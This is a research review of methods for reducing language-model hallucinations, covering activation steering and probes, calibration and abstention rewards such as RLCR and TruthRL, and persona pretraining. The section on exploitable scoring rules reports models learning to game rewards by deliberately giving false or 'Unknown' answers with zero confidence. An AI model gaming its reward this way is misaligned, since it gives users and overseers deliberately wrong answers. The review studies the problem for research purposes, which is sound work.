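Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested in *Detection Without Correction* whether a direction in a model's activations that detects errors can also fix them. They asked seven open models 500 trivia questions and trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the four models with more than a billion parameters, the best probes scored between 0.66 and 0.73, where guessing would score 0.5. The researchers then computed the average difference between activations for right and wrong answers, and added it to the models' activations at six strengths. Steering corrected none of the wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

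The result is striking because even the best model had roughly 180 wrong answers to correct. But the intervention was much weaker than ITI, which changes 48 heads at every word. Roy and colleagues changed one layer at one position, just before the first word of the answer. Half of their 42 settings also pushed towards errors, since the strengths ran from −3 to +3 standard deviations. None of the models had more than 7 billion parameters, and only one had been through post-training. Roy and colleagues say they can't tell from their experiment whether the direction merely accompanies errors or whether a broader change along it would work.

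Their probes also detected errors poorly. In each of the four larger models, the probability the model gave to its own answer predicted whether the answer was right better than the probes did. Because the probes' directions track errors only loosely, they are weak candidates for controlling those errors.

### Errors on known and unknown answers

A broader intervention did correct some trivia answers. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) first asked three open models each question six times. They treated an answer as known if the model was right every time, and as unknown if it was never right. Then they looked for prompts that made the models get known answers wrong. For example, Gemma 2 9B correctly called a solid with five flat faces a pentahedron, but it answered "pentagon" when the prompt told it to be fully correct and factual and gave a different example question.

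Simhi and colleagues steered 48 attention heads, as in ITI, and built separate vectors for errors on known and unknown answers. On trivia questions, steering corrected these shares of the errors:

| Model | Known answers | Unknown answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 18–21% | 5–7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13–17% | 5–7% |
| Mistral 7B | 14–19% | 6–7% |

The ranges cover four kinds of prompt. Steering was about two to four times as effective when the model had shown it could answer. The vectors came from averages over hundreds of other examples, so they couldn't have contained the answers that steering produced. This supports the view that pretraining had already taught the models those facts and that something later in the process blocked them.

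Still, at least about four fifths of the errors on known answers remained. The few successes on unknown answers probably include facts that the models had stored but didn't produce in six attempts, like the hidden facts that Gekhman and colleagues found with a probe. These successes also make it seem more likely that Roy and colleagues failed completely because their intervention was narrow than because of a general limit on steering.

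### Directions that detect errors but don't control them

Even if a probe detects false answers almost perfectly, changing the activations it reads may not correct them. The probe may be reading a by-product of the process that leads to an answer, or information that later layers don't use.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found this pattern in Gemma 2 2B. They asked the model questions about real and invented places, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. The model's activations separated the two groups of questions perfectly from the fifth layer on. Yet adding the average difference between the groups' activations made the model refuse less and invent more. By contrast, a single vector both detected and removed unwanted formatting marks around computer code every time.

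The researchers also built one direction from cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately", and another from words that begin a refusal. The first direction separated real places from invented ones, but shifting the model's activations along it only partly reduced made-up answers. The two directions were about 83 degrees apart, where 90 degrees would mean no overlap. Turning the first direction 15 degrees towards the second worked better. The model then refused 73% of questions with obviously invented names and 60% of questions with plausible invented names, and wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real things.

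The angle was almost the same before and after instruction tuning, which Galeone and colleagues take as evidence that the gap comes from pretraining. This evidence is weak, because both directions come from the vectors the model uses to choose output words, and tuning may barely change those vectors. We can therefore infer little from the angle about links formed in earlier layers. Post-training could still connect name recognition to refusing, as Ferrando and colleagues' experiments suggest. Galeone and colleagues also warn that the angle doesn't predict how easy a behaviour is to steer.

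A probe can detect the right answer in a model's activations even when steering those activations corrects few wrong answers. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 patient descriptions to Qwen 2.5 7B. Of these, 144 involved an urgent hazard, and the model identified 65 and missed 79. A probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with a score of 0.98, where guessing would score 0.5. Steering at ordinary strength corrected 5 of the missed hazards but made the model miss 5 it had identified, while a random vector corrected 7. Steering at ten times the ordinary strength corrected 19 and caused 4 new misses.

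The probe's score probably overstates how well the model had identified the hazards. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases came from real patient messages. A probe that only told these two kinds of text apart would score about 0.83. The task also requires a judgment about urgency, so it doesn't directly test whether steering can bring out a stored fact. But the results show that researchers need to count the correct answers that steering makes wrong as well as the errors it fixes.

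### Sensitivity to strength and wording

A steering vector can have the right direction and still fail because it is applied too weakly or too strongly. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered answers from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. Another model judged whether each answer showed the intended feature and still made sense. As strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell, because weak steering did nothing and strong steering produced nonsense. Overall, between 11% and 23% of answers succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector.

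No single strength worked well for most cases because the useful range differed widely between features and models. For one type of vector, the useful strengths in one model were more than 20 times smaller than in the other two. The features concerned style and topic, such as using emojis or mentioning machine learning, so the success rates don't apply to truthfulness, though the need to tune the strength probably does. Fan and colleagues could often predict the outcome from activations during the first few words, so a developer could abandon a bad setting early.

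In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead kept each method's strength fixed and varied the prompts. Their version of ITI, which adds a vector at a single layer, raised the average probability that Llama-2-7B-Chat assigned to the right option from 0.59 to 0.83 on multiple-choice questions designed to detect hallucination. When they added a role for the model to play or rewrote the prompt's template, the probability was only 0.68. On Qwen 2.5 7B, steering raised the probability only from 0.46 to 0.51, even with ordinary prompts.

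When the questions were encoded as strings of letters and digits, Llama's probability fell to 0.48, about what guessing would give. This may be weak evidence about steering, because a small model may be unable to read such questions at all.

Ding and colleagues also required each method to control the model, preserve its general abilities and keep working when the prompt changed. On a test of refusing requests, ITI failed all three requirements in all four models, although it had raised the models' accuracy on ordinary prompts. These failures depend partly on the thresholds the researchers chose. They also set each method's strength to maximize control, which makes damage to other abilities more likely.

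### Making a model sound less sure

Steering can also change how certain an answer sounds. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models answer trivia questions and used a larger model to rate how much doubt each answer expressed. They averaged the activations for questions that drew the most doubtful answers and subtracted the average for those that drew the most confident ones. Adding the resulting vector $r$ made answers sound less certain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain.

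The method needs to add doubt only where it belongs. For a question $x$, let $s(x)$ measure how much the model's sampled answers differ in meaning, and let $v(x)$ measure how much doubt its wording expresses. When a detector flags a likely hallucination, the method changes the activations by

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha(x)\,r, \qquad \alpha(x) = \min\big(\max(s(x) - v(x),\, 0),\ \alpha_{\max}\big)$$

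If a model gives a different birthday each time but states every one flatly, $s$ is high, $v$ is low and the push is strong. If it always gives the same date, there is no push. Averaged over three sets of questions, Llama 3.1 8B changed as follows:

| Type of answer | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| Wrong and confident | 32.4% | 22.3% |
| Wrong but hedged | About 0% | 3.4% |
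| Declined to answer | 19.1% | 27.9% |

Confident errors fell by nearly a third, but the model also gave about two fewer right answers per hundred questions. Only about a third of the removed errors became hedged answers, and most of the rest became refusals. Huang recommends measuring how many questions a model answers separately from how many of its answers are wrong. Among the answers the model gave, the share that were wrong fell only from 40% to 36%. The main benefit for a user is that the model withholds more of its doubtful answers or adds a warning to them.

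A vector derived from one trivia dataset reduced confident errors on Natural Questions from 40.2% to 26.2%, the same reduction as a vector derived from Natural Questions itself. A random vector of the same size reduced them only to 35.2%. In a model with 70 billion parameters, the method reduced confident errors from 29.7% to 23.5%.

Measuring $s$ requires the model to answer each question several times. Estimating $s$ with probes avoids this, but removed only a little over half as many confident errors as measuring it did. The method also misses mistakes that the model repeats. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) shows that a model can give a wrong answer with high certainty even though it answers the same question correctly when the prompt is different.

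These results fit the view that models have usable information about their own uncertainty but don't express it by default. The results don't show that steering gives models new information, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that making a model express doubt doesn't necessarily correct its answer.

### Why steering can't supply a missing fact

Suppose a user asks for the birthday of a little-known chemist. If the model gives the right date for some wordings of the question and a wrong one for others, steering may bring out the right date. If it gives a different date each time, steering can make it express doubt or decline to answer. But a general truth direction can't supply a date the model never learned, because the direction is the same no matter whose birthday the user asks about. A developer could build a vector that pushes the model towards a particular date, but would need to know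 the right date already.

For facts like this, activations are more useful as a signal to look elsewhere for the answer. Roy and colleagues suggest reading a probe before the model writes its first word, so that a system can search for evidence or abstain instead of inventing an answer. Their own probes were too weak to rely on for this. The one for Qwen 2.5 7B scored only 0.63 before the first word, so it would miss many errors and flag many right answers. Galeone and colleagues got much better results with invented places, which suggests that early warnings may work best when the model doesn't recognise the subject at all.

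## How far do rewards for calibrated answers work?

Developers often train models to reason by rewarding only correct answers, because a program can check answers to maths and coding problems. A wrong guess and "I don't know" therefore earn the same reward. Researchers have measured how this training affects models' confidence, and have tested rewards that also depend on how sure the model says it is.

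### What correctness-only rewards do to confidence

Suppose that, as far as a model can tell, one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. If the model gives the first answer a share $s$ of the time, its average reward is

$$0.6s + 0.4(1-s) = 0.4 + 0.2s$$

This is highest at $s = 1$, so training pushes the model to give the first answer every time. A calibrated base model would give it about 60% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues used this kind of spread across answers to measure a model's confidence, but training for correctness alone tends to remove it.

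Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found that Qwen3-8B became more overconfident during training on competition maths. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its accuracy also improved, but the part of its calibration error that comes from overconfidence grew from 0.312 to 0.362.

Reinforcement finetuning also makes models less likely to abstain. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models on about 40,000 competition problems and tested them on problems that have no answer. One problem asks which number somebody erased from a list of consecutive integers, given the average of the rest, but doesn't say where the list starts. A model trained in the usual way assumed the list had 18 numbers and gave an answer. On unanswerable problems written by people, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct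 declined 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards, even though the prompt allowed it to say "I don't know".

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. After this training, the same model declined to answer 85% of the unanswerable maths problems and 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live. Compared with correctness-only training, its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on school maths and from 57% to 50% on a set of competition problems.

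But "I don't know" still earned no reward when a problem had an answer, so the model gained by guessing on solvable problems that were too hard for it. Shi and colleagues also measured accuracy only on maths, so a model that declined every factual question, including those it could answer, would have done just as well on their factual test.

### Rewarding the right confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 after its answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

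$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its average reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the answer most likely to be right also gets the highest average reward. An answer with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for one with a 30% chance.

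RLCR counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so that response earns at most 0, which is less than any guess that might be right can earn. RLCR therefore teaches a model to answer every question and state its confidence. A user or program then has to decide which answers to trust.

Damani and colleagues started from the base model Qwen 2.5 7B and trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions, covering trivia, science, maths and common sense:

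| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness-only reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness-only reward, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

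The correctness-only model had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as a model that always claimed to be certain and was right 63% of the time. Its error on the other tests is also consistent with constant certainty. RLCR nearly eliminated the error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On the other tests it halved the error, but an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still large. Damani and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the model can still give high confidence to answers that contradict each other.

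Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the prompt, which tells the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Adding this analysis to the correctness-only model reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing it from the RLCR model raised the error from 0.03 to 0.09.

Training on maths gave similar results. Compared with correctness-only training, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 on maths and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other subjects. Adding a short round of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR reduced the error on other subjects to 0.18, but accuracy on those subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. Damani and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning made the model forget things, as it did in the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues.

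### Does better calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that training an overconfident model for accuracy conflicts with training it for calibration. If the model tends to be surer of its right answers, a training step that makes right answers more likely also raises its confidence, which is already too high. They therefore reward the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. On five maths tests, this matched the accuracy of correctness-only training and beat RLCR by 4.3%. The proof for RLCR covers only which behaviour earns the most reward, so the two goals could still conflict during training.

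In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) also trained Qwen3-8B on maths but found no such loss. RLCR reached 65.3% accuracy on maths tests, compared with 64.2% for the correctness-only reward, and the two were level on other subjects. Any loss of accuracy is probably small and depends on the details of training.

### Scoring rules that a model can exploit

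The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but adding it to the correctness reward has a bad side effect. A right answer then earns $1 + \ln q$ and a wrong one earns $\ln(1-q)$. With $q = p$, the expected reward is

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, the expected reward is $0.5 - 0.69$, or about −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with $q = 0$, earns $\ln 1 = 0$. The model therefore earns more by deliberately giving a false answer and stating zero confidence in it whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

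Squared error causes the same problem if its weight is too large. With a weight of $k$, a calibrated answer earns $p - kp(1-p)$. At $k = 2$ this is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. A weight of 1, as in RLCR, is the largest for which an answer that is more likely to be correct always earns more.

In July 2026, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, showed that models do learn to exploit such rewards. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, and measured its accuracy at three levels of difficulty:

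| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error alone | About 0% | About 0% | About 0% |

Doubling the weight of the squared-error penalty reduced accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as we would expect if the model gives up when it is unlikely to be right. Some models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The effect varied by dataset, from almost no change in accuracy on one set of maths problems to almost zero accuracy on another. A logarithmic score with about a fifth of the weight caused no such drop.

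Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, in which a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is the answering threshold. Suppose a model that states confidence $q$ counts as answering at every threshold below $q$ and abstaining at every threshold above it. If we add up its scores over all thresholds, giving each the weight $2(1-t)$, we get

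$$\text{right: } \int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2 \qquad \text{wrong: } -\int_0^q 2t\,dt = -q^2$$

These are exactly the RLCR rewards, so RLCR in effect trains a model for every threshold at once. Other weights give rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. In most of Tan and colleagues' experiments, the trained models' confidence shifted in the expected direction.

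Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a model to predict whether an attempt to buy something on a simulated shopping site would succeed, and found that six different calibration rewards worked about equally well. But the model learned from recordings of finished attempts. It couldn't make an attempt fail in order to be right about the failure, so it had no way to exploit a badly chosen reward.

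### Rewarding abstention directly

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to decide whether to answer, without asking them to state their confidence. A right answer gets a reward of 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, as in AA-Omniscience's net score.

The training method compares each reply with the model's other replies to the same question and makes the better-than-average ones more likely. Suppose the model writes one false answer and one "I don't know". If both earn −1, the model learns nothing. TruthRL gives the "I don't know" 0, which is above the average of −0.5, so abstention becomes more likely. If most of the other replies are right, the abstention is below average and becomes less likely. The same reward therefore discourages abstention on questions the model can answer and encourages it on questions it can't.

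The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on one set of factual questions and tested it on four, without documents to consult. Averaged over the four sets, the results per 100 questions were:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on right answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 |
| R-Tuning ("I don't know" for questions the model couldn't answer) | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
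| Reinforcement learning, 1 for right and −1 for anything else | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

TruthRL abstained about as often as R-Tuning but got 11 more questions right and 13 fewer wrong, so it was better at choosing which questions to decline. Compared with the two-valued reward, it produced about 6 fewer right answers and 43 fewer wrong ones. When the models could consult documents, it produced 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones.

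R-Tuning's abstention also generalised poorly to school maths, where the model declined to answer 91% of problems. The model trained with TruthRL declined under 3% and was slightly more accurate than before that training. On the hardest factual questions, which almost no method got right, it abstained on 84.5% and answered the rest wrongly.

Wei and colleagues also tried an extra reward for abstaining on questions the model had failed before training. It didn't help, and they suggest that such labels go out of date as the model learns. In a further test, they changed what an abstention earned:

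| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They prefer a reward of 0 for abstaining because it gives the largest difference between right and wrong answers. But that measure also counts an abstention as 0, so it favours that reward. If an abstention is worth half a right answer, the last version scores highest, at 51.6 points to 49.2.

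### Several answers with a confidence for each

A single answer doesn't show the alternatives a model considered. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, March 2026) extended RLCR so that a model lists several answers and gives each one a confidence. The model earns a point for each right answer, minus the average squared error of its confidences. For a patient with a fever who was coughing blood, one trained model listed tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%.

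On medical diagnoses, this model's lists contained more right answers than three separate answers sampled from an ordinary RLCR model, scoring 0.77 instead of 0.65, and took less than half as much text. The lists had no repeats, while the RLCR model often repeated itself. But the first diagnosis on the list was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for ordinary RLCR. On programming tasks, the first solution on the list was right more often than ordinary RLCR's, at 48% compared with 27%.

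This kind of training suits questions with a few plausible answers, because it rewards a model for giving the alternatives that training only for correctness tends to suppress. It doesn't help much when the model doesn't know someone's birthday, since listing three dates out of 365 is almost as uninformative as giving one.

### Confidence outside the training subjects

Calibration rewards work much better on subjects similar to the training questions. Wang and colleagues traced part of the problem to habits the model has before reinforcement learning begins. Qwen3-8B and two other models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than one answer in twenty, whether or not they were right. Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence levels that the model tries. If the model states confidence level $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the push towards that level is

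$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for that level and $J$ is the average over all levels. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states either 95% or 30%. If it states 30% only once in a hundred times, the push towards the better level is about 0.004. If it states the two levels equally often, the push is about 0.106, or 25 times as strong.

After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's confidence still varied too little. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Its calibration error was 14.5 percentage points on maths and 31.2 on other subjects.

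Wang and colleagues added a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and gave each one a target confidence, which was the average of the model's success rate on the question and that answer's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). They then chose training examples so that every confidence level appeared equally often. After this step, RLCR's calibration error fell to 8.6 points on maths and 18.2 on other subjects, and its accuracy rose slightly. Four other methods also improved.

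*CALIBER* (2026) reports that a model trained on maths was better calibrated than most of its rivals on science and trivia. It treats SimpleQA as much further from the training data and says that results on it should be judged separately.

For an agent that works through a task in many steps, the confidence that matters is its estimate of whether the whole task will succeed. Hathidara trained an agent on simulated household tasks and reduced its calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. From its first step, the agent could tell which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at telling a good attempt at a task from a bad one. Its confidence mostly reflected how hard the task was, so it would be of limited use for noticing when a particular attempt has gone wrong.

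### Long and disputed answers

All these rewards require a way to check whether the model was right. For a short question, the model's answer can be compared with a stored one. For long answers, *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has the model attach a confidence score from 0 to 10 to every sentence. Another model then checks each sentence against supporting documents, and the reward depends on how well the scores match the results. The trained models were better calibrated than earlier methods, and the improvement carried over to new sets of questions. They were also about 20 times faster than methods that sample many answers.

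The confidence reward doesn't penalise a false sentence if the model gives it a low confidence score. A model trained on this reward alone could get the maximum reward by writing obvious falsehoods with a score of 0 or truisms with a score of 10. The researchers therefore combine it with other rewards, including one for informative answers.

The method is also limited to facts, because people can't assess qualities such as creativity as objectively. The same difficulty arises when informed people disagree, for example about the causes of a war. Without an agreed answer, the model's confidence can't be checked, and if the developer picks one side, the model learns to predict that choice. Calibration rewards teach a model to estimate how likely its answer is to match the answer key. If the key wrongly lists arthritis as an effect of cracking one's knuckles, a perfectly trained model will give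 that answer with high confidence.

### Calibrated models can still be uninformative

A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that how well a model can separate its right answers from its wrong ones, which they call discrimination, limits attempts to remove hallucinations. On the usual measure of discrimination, where guessing scores 0.5, models in the studies they reviewed typically scored between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions.

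They simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong on 25% of questions and scores 0.71 on this measure. To bring its error rate down to 5% by abstaining, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. Out of 100 questions, it would give only 36 of its 75 right answers. With a score of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28% of them, and this share becomes small only at a score of about 0.95. The RLCR model scored 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on other subjects. Although it is well calibrated, using its confidence to remove most of its errors would probably mean withholding a similar share of its right answers.

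This tradeoff may explain why companies accept some hallucinations. Yona and colleagues found no leading model that combined high accuracy with very few errors on a version of SimpleQA. Gemini 4 Carbon comes closer on AA-Omniscience, but the test doesn't show how many of the declined questions the model would have answered correctly.

They propose that, instead of abstaining, models answer and say how sure they are. They call this "faithful uncertainty" and treat it as part of metacognition, a model's awareness of its own uncertainty and its ability to act on it. A model that would give the same answer nearly every time it was asked should state it plainly, and one that would often contradict itself should say it is unsure. Under this proposal, a wrong answer with a suitable warning isn't a hallucination, and the user keeps the right answers that abstention would have withheld. The same awareness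 could help an agent decide when to look something up.

Faithful uncertainty has a practical advantage over RLCR because it doesn't require an answer key. Its target is the model's own consistency, which a developer can measure by sampling several answers. But it makes a model honest only about its own confidence, so the model will still confidently state any misconception it has absorbed. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and accept that only better knowledge can correct them.

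Training models to hedge when they are uncertain is also difficult. Fixed examples of hedging go out of date as the model learns, just as fixed examples of "I don't know" do. A model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a name is rare, without using its own uncertainty. Users may prefer confident answers, but Yona and colleagues reply that a hedge can be brief and apply only to the doubtful part, such as a single date.

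The limit on discrimination may be temporary if better probes can find a clear signal for truth. Yona and colleagues accept that better probes might ease the trade-off, but they doubt that models represent truth clearly for every obscure fact. They note that truth probes transfer poorly between subjects, and that training models to confess faults hasn't carried over to hallucinations. Their claim that the limit is fundamental is still a conjecture, and the TruthRL results show that training can improve a model's choice of which questions to decline.

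### Changing the objective without changing pretraining

Damani and colleagues trained the same base model on the same questions with two different rewards, so their comparison isolates the effect of the reward much better than comparing commercial models does. Naboulsi had called for such an experiment. The result supports Kalai and colleagues' view that rewarding only right answers encourages unwarranted confidence. It also supports part of Bengio and colleagues' argument, since the model's stated confidence became more reliable once its reward depended on whether that confidence was justified.

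But the base model had learned by ordinary next-token prediction, so these gains didn't require a different kind of pretraining. The study's second model, which estimated confidence, also started from that base model and learned to predict which answers were right almost as well as RLCR did.

The large errors on unfamiliar subjects could still come from pretraining, but they don't show that pretraining has to change. Wang and colleagues found a tendency toward high confidence in models that had already been through post-training, and a round of fine-tuning weakened it. To find out whether pretraining limits what these rewards can achieve, researchers would have to apply the same reward to two models, one pretrained in the ordinary way and one pretrained for truth.

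## Does training for truth from the start last better?

To test whether timing matters, researchers have to train two models on the same data, give them the same post-training and change only when training for truth begins. If the early model is also trained on more text about honesty, its lead could come from that text. To see whether the effect lasts, they then have to give both models the same further training and test them again. A single run of each is weak evidence, because Wen and colleagues found that how well a model tracks truth can change from one checkpoint to the next.

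*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, August 2026) came closest to such a test, though it studied moral values rather than facts.

### Reflections in the training text

Minder and colleagues build on the persona argument that post-training mostly selects a character the model learned in pretraining. They wrote a 35-article constitution describing the character they wanted, with one group of articles on honesty. A language model then added short first-person reflections to about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token training set. Each reflection comments on the preceding text in light of the constitution. About half of the chosen text came from documents a classifier had marked as harmful, and the rest came from a random sample of harmless ones.

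The reflections average 53 tokens and make up about 0.55% of the training text. A marker comes before each one, and the same marker later opens the assistant's turn in conversations. The researchers also hid each reflection from the rest of its document, so it doesn't affect how the model predicts the text that follows. The training objective is still next-token prediction, so the experiment tests when to introduce a character rather than a new objective like the Scientist AI's.

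They trained five versions of a model with 3 billion parameters:

| Version | When the model sees reflections |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Never |
| Filtered | Never, and it doesn't learn from the harmful documents either |
| Early | Throughout pretraining |
| Late | Only in midtraining |
| Early and late | Throughout pretraining, and again in midtraining |

All five then had the same fine-tuning on 300,000 short conversations, with answers written in the voice of the same character. The early and late versions learned from the same reflections, but their training differed in other ways. The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, falls to zero during midtraining. The late version's midtraining also took almost three times as many steps as the final stage it replaced. Some of the difference between the two versions could come from the learning rate and the extra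 steps.

### What starting early changed

The first test has 678 questions, each with four possible actions, only one of which complies with the constitution. In one, somebody wants more households to join a town's composting scheme. Sharing the real figures complies, while hanging door tags that shame people who haven't joined doesn't. The early version chose the right action 66.7% of the time and the ordinary version 55.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

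The second test uses moral dilemmas that the training never targeted. In one, an AI system discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and can either report them or hide them so that patients keep the drug. The early version chose a risky action, such as deceiving people, 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary version, while the late version showed no improvement.

Minder and colleagues also used the dilemmas to rank 16 values. They treated each dilemma as a match between the values behind the two actions and scored the results with a method similar to chess ratings. Truthfulness and justice ranked highest in both versions trained on reflections from the start. Learning and creativity ranked highest in the other three, although the constitution mentions neither.

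The researchers ran the same comparison on a smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of text. The table shows the early version's lead in percentage points:

| Test | Lead over late version, smaller model | Lead over late version, larger model | Lead over ordinary version, smaller model | Lead over ordinary version, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution, all questions | 9 | About the same | 11 | 11.5 |
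| Constitution, hard questions | 7 | 14 | 6 | 18 |
| Dilemmas | 4 | 19 | 2 | 18 |

The advantage of starting early therefore grew on the harder tests. But this trend rests on two data points that differ in both model size and amount of text, and the reported margins of error don't include variation between training runs. In the smaller model, truthfulness ranked only 13th of 16 in every version. The finding most relevant to truth has so far appeared at only one scale.

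Early training also did little by itself. Before post-training, the early version scored 52.1% on the constitution questions and the ordinary version 49.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap appeared during fine-tuning. The early version largely lost its advantage on the dilemmas when the researchers fine-tuned on the original answers to the same prompts instead of answers in the character's voice. Minder and colleagues call the link between the two stages "persona binding".

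Another experiment shows that some of what the early version learned did come from pretraining. The researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The early version still cited those articles at 21% of its usual rate, while the ordinary version never cited them.

Midtraining was enough to protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. The late version resisted them at least as well as the early one.

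### Why this isn't a test of factual accuracy

A model that ranks truthfulness first can still invent a birthday it doesn't know. The five versions scored similarly on general knowledge and reasoning, so there is no sign that the reflections taught the model more facts. The results are more relevant to honesty than to factual accuracy, because dilemmas about deception were among those where the early version improved most.

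Even the evidence on honesty comes from models choosing between given actions. The researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to each option, because models this small often hedged or refused when they wrote freely. They also audited the benchmark dilemmas' labels for risky behaviour and kept only the 43% that were clearly correct.

Training a model to have better values or safer behaviour may not make it more factually accurate. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for safety in some training runs and for factual accuracy in others, and found that training for one didn't improve the other.

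### Rewarding facts before post-training

Tan and colleagues at Meta replaced next-token prediction with a task closer to what chatbots do. The model reads part of a document and writes 16 versions of the next 128 tokens. A larger, post-trained model compares each version with the real continuation and gives it 1 point if it finds no hallucination, 0.5 for a possible one and 0 for a definite one. A second score rewards general quality. Training with DPO then makes the best attempt more likely and the worst less likely.

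This method raised a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's average score on tests of factual accuracy from 42.3 to 57.6, compared with 44.0 after further ordinary pretraining. The same judge model graded most of these tests, so part of the gain could come from learning what that judge accepts. But the new model also did better on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which need no judge. On the version with one right option, its score rose from 22.4% to 27.7%.

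The starting model had already finished pretraining, so this result concerns a stage between pretraining and post-training. Tan and colleagues also trained models from random weights, but they tested those only for safety and quality.

Despite its name, *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) also starts from finished base models. The paper attributes many false answers to uneven training text. If the text has a thousand sentences about brand A's red shoes for every one about brand B's blue shoes, a model may learn to answer "red" when asked about either brand. The method makes the common false answer less likely while teaching the model the rare true one.

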